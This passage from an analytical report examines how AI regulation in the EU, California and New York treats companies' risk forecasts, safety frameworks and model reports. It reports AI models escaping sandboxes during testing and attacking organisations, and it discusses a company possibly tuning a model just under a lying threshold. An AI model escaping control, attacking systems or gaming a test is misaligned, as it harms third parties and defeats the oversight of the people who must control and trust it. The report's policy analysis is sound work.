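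In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box", and on 11 September he raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases.

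In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said they concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. The Commission later also asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response, according to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). These accounts do not list the tier-timeline estimate among the topics.

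Still, the question about changes to risk assessment comes close to an outcome check, because it starts from something that happened and works back to what the company had expected. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also describes, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell argue that the regulator is poorly equipped for such work. They object that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims such as those about computing power and test results. Computing power and test results would also be the most useful evidence for judging a timeline estimate, since a company that has just tripled its training budget should rarely be moving its estimated dates later.

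In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission says it has only sent requests and is assessing the replies.

A formal case would face a legal obstacle because the Act exempts research, and both sets of incidents happened during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this argument some support because it covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its release. To make the case, the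 Commission would have to establish what OpenAI and Anthropic should have foreseen before the summer, and the best evidence would be the scenarios and estimates in the companies' files.

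## California and New York: safety frameworks with legal force

California's SB 53 requires less prediction than the EU Code, but it makes a company's own promises enforceable. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from 1 January 2027. Neither law requires a tier-timeline estimate or any other dated forecast, but both provide evidence of what companies will put in writing once a state can penalise them for departing from it.

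### What SB 53 requires

The Act covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It targets "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

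California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* contains the core duties. A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, its use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model in internal use gets around oversight. A company with a poor approach to any of these can comply by describing it accurately. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and, if they make a material change, publish the new text with a justification within 30 days.

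Companies must publish a transparency report with each new model. Much of the report is routine information, such as the release date and the languages the model supports. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies can meet the requirement by publishing a system card that contains all this information.

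Some models are released only after months of use inside the company, or never. For these, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does this every three months unless it sets another "reasonable schedule". The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report on these incidents, with the companies' names removed.

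A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The ban exempts statements the developer made honestly and with reasonable grounds at the time. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which reach $1 million per violation.

SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements but not the separate duty to comply with the framework. If a company publishes an honest, well-reasoned estimate that its model has a 5% chance of enabling a major cyberattack within a year, and the attack happens in the third month, the exception protects the estimate. If the company's framework promises that two outside teams will test every model, and it releases a model after one team drops out, it has broken the framework. The exception doesn't cover that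 breach, even if the company acted in good faith.

### New York's additions and the threat from Washington

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to resemble California's SB 53, and the rewrite removed the ban. The amended law is largely the same as SB 53, but it will have a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours, and a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will oversee developers and report annually. Penalties will rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

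New York's new office may matter more than the fines because its staff will have the job of reading frameworks. They could compare each year's frameworks with the previous year's, though the Act does not require them to grade anything. California, by contrast, sends its documents to an emergency-management agency and leaves enforcement to a busy law office.

Federal law could still override both statutes (pre-emption). In 2025 Congress dropped a proposed ban on state AI regulation. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 36 state attorneys general then opposed an attempt to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state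 statute.

The 2026 proposals to override state AI laws differ mainly in what would replace them. In March, the White House recommended overriding the state laws without any federal requirement for safety frameworks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

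None of these had become law by early December 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterm elections, although the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies have begun to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump laid out.

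A duty of care would both encourage and discourage forecasting. Courts that apply such a duty usually ask what a reasonable company would have foreseen, so a developer could lose because it never looked for a risk. But if it found a 10% risk and went ahead, its own forecast would be the plaintiff's strongest evidence.

### An event without a date

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by deaths and damage that can be measured afterwards, so a forecast of such an event could be checked. The legislature could have required each developer to state the probability that its model would contribute to such an event within a year of release. Instead, developers must describe thresholds and report whether a model has crossed them, which they can do without forecasting anything about the following year.

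Adding a date and a probability would not have helped much with the catastrophe itself, because honest estimates would be tiny and the Brier score barely distinguishes a small risk from none. Forecasting smaller failures is more promising because they can happen often enough to test the predictions quickly. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the state's November 2026 suit against OpenAI, alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing.

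As an invented example, a company tells the Office of Emergency Services that it expects five losses of control next quarter, and twelve occur. If the incidents are independent and the true average really is five, the chance of twelve or more is

$$P(X \ge 12) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{11}\frac{e^{-5}\,5^k}{k!} \approx 0.5\%$$

One quarter would be enough to show that the company had probably underestimated the problem. Incidents tend to cluster, because one flaw in a test environment can let many agents out at once. A regulator would therefore need to allow for more variation, but this test would still be much faster than waiting for a catastrophe.

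The office already receives reports of serious incidents and the companies' summaries of internal risk. To compare them, it would need a number in the summaries and a broader definition of an incident. Three of the Act's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the fourth covers models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Most of the 80 would probably not qualify as critical safety incidents.

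### Anthropic writes a second document

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and it endorsed SB 53. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework rather than making the existing policy its legal framework. Anthropic said the new document would cover SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the older one would remain "our voluntary safety policy" and describe best practice even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

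Both documents sort dangerous capabilities into tiers. The compliance framework covers cyber offence, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also covers incident response and the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Under the version of the scaling policy in force when the law took effect, a model that reached a given capability level had to have the safeguards specified for that level, and Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not provide them.

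Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to companies' safety policies. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes the compliance framework as "significantly thinner", with risk tiers but no binding mitigations. On this account, only the vague compliance document is enforceable, not the detailed commitments.

Anthropic explains the split in a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which "is not designed to be comprehensive" because the company wants it to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. Where regulations require something else, the company writes, "we will address them through separate documents". This reasoning has some merit. A policy that has to satisfy California, New York and Brussels will fill up with material on reporting channels and corporate responsibility,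 and engineers who need to know when to stop a training run may miss the guidance meant for them.

A wish for focus explains why Anthropic would write a second document, but not why that document should omit the first one's consequences. An appendix would have kept the engineers' page short. Staff at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, also think the separation was unnecessary.

SB 53 requires a company to comply with its framework, which for Anthropic is now the compliance document rather than the voluntary scaling policy. The law's ban on misleading statements still covers the scaling policy, because it applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. California could therefore act if Anthropic claimed to follow the scaling policy and secretly did not, but SB 53's rule about justifying changes would not apply if Anthropic openly changed it. The law fully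 protects only the commitments a company keeps in its compliance document, although Anthropic wrote that the law ensures "these commitments can't be abandoned quietly". In February 2026, Anthropic publicly dropped the pause commitment from its scaling policy.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it had its own policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, but no separate legal framework. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the policy's "high" level for cybersecurity.

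The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model at that level. Misalignment means that the model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving its users or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before release.

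OpenAI replied that its critics had misread the policy, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, it said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability. It based that judgement on substitute tests and expert opinion because, it said, it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

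OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, because a model that needs a human every few minutes has fewer chances to carry out a scheme of its own. But the Midas Project's objection is about what the policy required on the day of release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous, and Gallagher reports that Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, who write about AI safety, reached the same conclusion. Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, it settled the ambiguity in its own favour in the report that accompanied the product, and a commitment that the company can interpret at that point does little to constrain the release.

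The substitute tests raise another problem. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led the field in completing tasks autonomously. If nobody can measure a capability properly, a rule that depends on it will favour whoever judges it, which in this case was OpenAI. No independent body could decide the matter before the model shipped.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has since announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

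California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into OpenAI after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September, and the state sued on 16 November. The caption of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the unfair competition law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes. The state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

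### OpenAI's two frameworks and Google's one

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its own legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as both its SB 53 framework and its public summary for the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) says the purpose is to be transparent about how its practices align with new legal requirements, and calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. EU enforcement was due to start in August, so OpenAI had reason to write the document whether or not the February dispute influenced it.

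The two documents define danger in almost the same words. In the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, a model is at the high level for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". In the Governance Framework, a Tier 2 model helps small organisations by "removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". At the top level, both describe a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

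Under the Preparedness Framework, when a model reaches the top level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Governance Framework has no such provision. In it, OpenAI writes that it "tailors these measures to the capability of a model and its deployment, as appropriate", and that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", which it does not quantify. The Governance Framework also omits the link between high cyber capability and misalignment safeguards, which was the subject of the February dispute.

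The legal document is stronger than the 2025 Preparedness Framework in some respects. It covers harmful manipulation and has tiers for loss of control, neither of which is a main category in the older framework. It also omits that framework's clause allowing OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. However, OpenAI describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory and has set no tiers for manipulation. On outside review, OpenAI states only that "we may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which doesn't require it to consult anyone.

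Internal use proved to be the weak spot. The processes in the Governance Framework apply to models that OpenAI has released, "and in some cases internally". In a passage on insider threats, OpenAI states that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in a closed environment with limited access to the internet. Less than two months later, experimental models escaped and attacked Hugging Face. The statement about sandboxing may have accurately described the system's design, but it did not indicate how often OpenAI expected the sandbox to fail, which outsiders needed to know.

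Google kept a single framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's staff, tentatively welcomes that decision and finds the April 2026 version better than its predecessor. Google now tracks some capabilities at a lower level, before they become severe, and has raised its security standard. Yet some of the wording is as vague as any in the other companies' legal texts. One threshold applies when a model's abilities mean that human control "cannot be ruled out as being significantly undermined", but the framework does not specify which tests would determine this. Outside parties may take part "as needed". Keeping a single framework prevents a company from putting its firm commitments in a separate document that courts cannot enforce, but the commitments in that framework can still be vague.

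### What a company learns about specific promises

OpenAI's best defence in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was the imprecision of its own policy. If the policy had listed the model by name as requiring safeguards, OpenAI would have had to delay the release, change the policy first, or admit a breach.

xAI shows how exposed a precise promise can be. In August 2025 it published a threshold that anyone could check: it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, it released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%. Outsiders could see both the apparent breach and the narrow pass because xAI had given a number. A promise to deploy only models of "acceptable honesty" would have drawn no such criticism.

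The size of the penalty makes matters worse, because it is too small to make a company keep an expensive promise but large enough to discourage it from making one. Suppose a promised safeguard would delay a release by two weeks, at a cost to the company of $20 million. A company that cared only about money would break the promise and pay the $1 million fine, but it would do better still to leave the promise out of its framework and avoid the fine. The Attorney General might count several violations, and bad publicity could cost more than the fine, but both give the company more reason to omit the promise.

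Attaching firm consequences to a risk assessment can also distort it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's scaling policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. The German banks had a comparable incentive under Basel II, and their estimates did shift.

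Candid forecasts also create legal risk outside SB 53. In its complaint, California calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and notes that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same month, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". SB 53's good-faith exception does not protect companies from claims under other laws. Companies that sell shares to the public face further liability for their statements about risk.

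But Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept their voluntary policies, which suggests that detailed commitments benefit them, perhaps with customers or staff. OpenAI must also want more than to minimise its exposure, because it said in August that a coming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work until it could install stronger security controls.

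### Whether the law should prescribe more

According to Gallagher, the policy writer Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's lack of prescriptive standards is arguably a strength. AI changes too quickly for legislators to define the best standards, so people who understand the technology should take the lead. If a 2023 law had mandated particular tests, companies would now have to run tests that every frontier model passes. Anthropic likewise praised SB 53 for "preserving flexibility".

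Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical standards but objects to leaving the task to the companies. Auditing alone would not solve the problem. An auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find that it had complied, since in Gallagher's view Anthropic designed the document to be easy to comply with. This limits the earlier finding that a strong independent audit greatly reduces harm. Gallagher prefers the model used in financial accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards and a federal agency oversees it.

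Ball's argument is strong against laws that fix which tests developers must run, but it is weak against laws that fix only the format of their predictions. A law could require each prediction to state an event, a date and a probability, and leave the choice of tests and safeguards to the developer. That requirement would not go out of date when the models changed, because a probability can be right or wrong about any technology.

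Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, considers the gap in coverage a mistake.

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, called on 21 August for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wants developers to have to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stronger security requirements throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez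 that these rules might be necessary but could also act as a "moat" against smaller rivals that cannot afford them. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that young companies often cannot absorb such costs.

OpenAI's proposal does not include forecasts, but it would produce the missing record of outcomes needed to check a company's predictions. A company can't tell whether it correctly predicted how often its models would escape unless it knows how often they did. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

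## What model reports predicted and what followed

AI companies publish a system card or similar model report with most major releases, and Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports that cover several models together. Readers can use these documents to check whether companies wrote more once the law required it, and whether their predictions came true. Several groups have measured how much companies wrote, but almost nobody has tried to measure how accurate the predictions were, so the evidence on accuracy has to come from scattered statements.

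### Reports before and after the duties applied

In the months before the EU duties began on 2 August 2025, model reports were often late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not publish a model card for it until August.

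Reporting seemed to improve by the end of the year. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out in November, the same month as the model, with test results in five areas of risk. But the law may not be the reason. The AI Act gives developers until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance, the Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026, and Google had adopted its safety framework in May 2024, before either law applied to it.

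California's SB 53 has required a transparency report with each new model since January 2026. In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking that law with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had published a safety report alongside the model, and the two sides argued about what the company had promised to do. A year earlier, critics had complained that reports were missing.

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades nine companies. Of its 37 indicators, 35 also appeared in the winter 2025 edition, which came out after the EU duties began but before California's SB 53 took effect. Among the eight companies graded in both editions, Meta's grade rose, three stayed the same, and four fell, including OpenAI's (C+ to C) and xAI's (D to F). The two new indicators concern real-world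 harm and military use, and adding them may explain part of the decline. The evidence ran to 3 June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect, and the reviewers saw no general improvement.

The institute also urged four of the nine companies to publish a full safety framework. Three are Chinese, and the fourth is Mistral, a French company that ranked last overall and is subject to the most detailed duty anywhere to foresee AI harms. Mistral has signed the EU Code, which requires signatories to publish only a summary of their framework, and only where necessary, so it may have given the AI Office a document that the reviewers never saw.

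### What the scores count

The institute asked seven experts to read the evidence on each company and give it a letter grade in each of six domains, using whatever weights they thought right. It then converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them. Anthropic came first with 2.66, and Mistral scored 0.33. In the risk assessment domain, a company does well if it tests for many dangerous capabilities, tries hard to bring them out, runs trials with human participants, and lets outsiders test the model and review the results. The grade doesn't depend on whether the company's assessment from last year turned out to be right.

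The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, gives a company a point for each of 100 items of information it discloses, on matters such as training data, computing power and how people use the model. The average score in the December 2025 edition was 40, down from 58 the year before, though the researchers had also changed the indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Because the points are for disclosure, an honest but badly mistaken risk assessment earns as much as a good one.

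*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) came closer to forecasting. It scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any competitor on every criterion. It would score 51% overall and 75% on risk governance, which covers matters such as audits and who has the power to decide. It would score only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity, and which measurements would show that a model had exceeded that level. Companies can therefore improve their governance by copying competitors, but they have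 no good example to copy when stating how much risk they will accept.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and that all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The scores reflect whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good or the company kept it. Nobody can say how they relate to forecast accuracy until someone measures that accuracy. A company with a chief risk officer, an audit committee and quarterly reviews could still forecast less accurately than a small team with a thin framework.

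### Six statements about the future

Most of a model report describes the model on the day of release. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not make structured claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. The few statements about the future tend to be vague, and some are ratings of present risk that imply a forecast. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave such a rating as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later adopt, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gave another.

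| Date | Statement | Where it appeared | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI expects coming models to reach its High level in biology | Voluntary post | OpenAI treated a model as High in July 2025, as a precaution |
| October 2025 | Bowman and colleagues rate the risk that misaligned models contribute to a catastrophe as very low | Voluntary report | No known catastrophe |
| November 2025 | Google finds that Gemini 3 Pro meets its cyber alert threshold, so a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment | Published framework report | Two earlier models had met the threshold without reaching the level |
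| December 2025 | OpenAI plans as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity | Voluntary post | Its next models did not; GPT-5.3-Codex did in February 2026 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rates misalignment risk as very low | Report under a voluntary policy | No known catastrophe; Anthropic raised the rating to low in August |
| February 2026 | Holden Karnofsky says Anthropic's leaders see a reasonable probability of crossing its top thresholds within two years | Personal account | Open until February 2028 |

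None of the six predictions has both a date and a probability. Only Karnofsky's has a deadline, and its "reasonable probability" could mean 15% or 60%. It also isn't clear that any company made one of these predictions because a law required it. Google's report comes closest, because Google had signed the EU Code and must send the AI Office a model report on much the same subjects.

OpenAI's biology warning looks like the best of these forecasts, though it was probably closer to advance notice than to a prediction. On 18 June 2025, the company said it expected upcoming models to reach the High level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. It released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High, 29 days later, so it was probably well into developing that model when it wrote the warning. OpenAI had made a harder forecast that February, five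 months before the release, when it wrote in a system card that its models were "on the cusp" of the level.

It's also unclear whether the event happened. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and had applied the High safeguards as a precaution. In May 2025, Anthropic likewise adopted stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. According to Karnofsky, more than nine months later, after a randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. OpenAI can count its forecast as correct, but the evidence may never show whether it was.

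The cyber warning of December 2025 was a weaker forecast. OpenAI wrote that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. If "could" counts as 50%, as in Mandel and Barnes' scoring, each new model adds 0.25 to the total whether or not it reaches the level, so the score can't show whether the forecast was good. The same post included more useful evidence that success on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. Readers could tell from those figures that the level was probably close, and OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High two months later.

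### Google's alert thresholds

Google has built a crude forecast into its testing. Its framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Google also sets an alert threshold below each level to flag when a model may reach that level before the next risk assessment.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think both met Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro later met it too. Google concluded each time that the model had not reached the critical level. If an alert is a forecast about the next model, the first two were false alarms. They may still have been worth having, because Google responded by keeping safeguards in place, which does much less harm than missing a dangerous model. Weather services over-forecast fog at airports for a similar reason, since unexpected fog is worse than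 a false alarm.

Gemini 3 Pro's results show that tests may give little warning. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first version of Google's test, but completed none of the 13 in the second version from start to finish. Because the first version had become too easy to measure further progress and the second was still too hard, a model could improve a great deal between those two levels of difficulty without its results changing much.

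In biology and chemistry, the alert ended for a different reason. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had met the alert threshold, and for a time Google couldn't rule out that it had reached the critical level. Google then revised its framework to focus on expected harm in the real world. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro, a more capable model, did not meet the alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on one of the biology benchmarks. Google kept its safeguards anyway. Focusing on harm is sensible, but the revision makes the two results impossible to compare, so nobody can say whether the first alert was a good forecast.

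Google describes its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". It uses them to rank scenarios and to get a rough sense of magnitude. For the risks of automating AI research, Google says it does "not endeavor to quantitatively model the effect" because these threats are abstract and have no history.

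For cyberattacks, Google could draw on past cases. It took more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, divided each into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, and asked one or two experts what each stage had cost and how much of it AI might automate. This is close to what a good forecaster would do. An outsider could question the choice of attacks, ask more than two experts, or compare the expected savings with those criminals later achieve. However, a model reaches Google's critical level when it gives enough help for "additional expected harm at severe scale", a definition that contains no number.

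### xAI's score of 49%

Grok 4.1 Thinking scored one percentage point under xAI's 50% limit on lying. xAI used MASK, a test that establishes what a model treats as true and then pressures it to say something else. The problem here is that xAI could influence the result.

Suppose that, if xAI had ignored the threshold while building the model, the score could have landed anywhere between 30% and 70% with equal probability. The chance of landing in the one-point band just under 50% would be 1 in 40, or 2.5%. If xAI had instead kept adjusting the model until it passed, the chance might be 50%. The observed score is then 20 times as likely under adjustment. Someone who initially thought adjustment had a 10% probability should now put it at

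$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.50}{0.10 \times 0.50 + 0.90 \times 0.025} \approx 69\%$$

These numbers are invented, and a different guess about the range would change the answer. The score could also have fallen near the limit by chance, and critics noticed it because it was so close, when they would not have written about a score of 38%.

Adjustment is not necessarily cheating either. If xAI trained the model to lie less and stopped when it met the limit, the threshold worked as intended, although a model that lies 49% of the time under pressure is still dishonest. It would be worse if xAI had trained the model on questions like those in the test, because the score would improve while the model kept lying elsewhere. An independent tester could find out which had happened by asking new questions. The 49% would be genuine if the model also lied about half the time on those, but not if it lied 70%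 of the time.

Even with an honestly measured score of 49%, a company may not have kept its promise. The margin of error on a test of 1,000 questions is about three points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 46% to 52%. To be confident of keeping the promise, the company would have needed a score of about 47% or lower.

### Anthropic removes the automatic penalty

Under its old scaling policy, Anthropic could have been forced to stop work because of its own findings. Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of the policy, has said that the top thresholds, which concerned the most serious weapons risks and the automation of AI research, implied that Anthropic would have to protect its models against state-backed attackers. He said its leaders thought it reasonably likely that a model would reach those thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to build such security in that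 time without pausing development, possibly for years.

If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of these lines, it could therefore suffer enormous damage, and in Karnofsky's view the public would gain little, since competitors would carry on. This created the pressure Karnofsky described, which he felt in judgements about safeguards as well as capabilities. His account supports his own case, since he had wanted to change the policy for about a year, but it is also an awkward admission for an employee. Anthropic gave the same incentive as one of its official reasons for the change, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Its main reason was that if it alone slowed down, less careful developers would take the lead.

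Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates functions that the old policy had combined. It recommends measures the whole industry would need to take to keep risks low. A separate roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic thinks it can meet. The risk reports describe how dangerous the company's current models are, and a bad finding no longer triggers a pause.

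The change should make the reports more honest, for the same reason that German banks gave less biased estimates of default when the estimates did not affect their capital. But it also takes away a reason to look hard. In the earlier illustration, a company whose reports nobody scores, and which pays nothing for a high number, has no reason to prefer any number over another, including the true one. Adding even a weak audit changes this. If the company faces an expected penalty of $a(r-p)^2$ for misreporting and a cost $c$ per unit of reported risk, its best report is

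$$r = p - \frac{c}{2a}$$

and when $c$ is zero the company reports exactly what it believes, however small $a$ is. So the case for version 3.0 depends heavily on the outside reviews that the policy also introduced.

In practice $c$ is not zero. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and an alarming risk report could still frighten investors, attract regulators or help a plaintiff. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic and its rivals for weakening their pledges to pause. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost", and the institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change. Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the policy forces the reports to be good. He hopes that outsiders will compare companies' reports and embarrass the companies whose reports are poor.

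### From "very low" to "low"

Bowman and colleagues put the risk from misaligned models at "very low, but not fully negligible" in October 2025. Anthropic still called it very low in February 2026, but raised the rating to low in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The old policy may have been holding the rating down, but the models had also become more dangerous, and one change in the rating isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

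Outside reviewers have mostly accepted Anthropic's conclusions but criticised its reasons. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of the February report on automated research and development, where Anthropic argued that a catastrophe from this source was very unlikely. Much of the evidence came from a survey of how staff used the model, Opus 4.6. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on this evidence alone. It agreed because Opus 4.6 had by then been public for some time, further tests had shown its limits, and nobody had reported that it had automated a whole field of research.

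The rating was therefore probably right, but Anthropic had not shown this when it published the report. An outcome check that recorded only whether the rating proved correct would give a perfect score to an assessment that METR considered inadequate.

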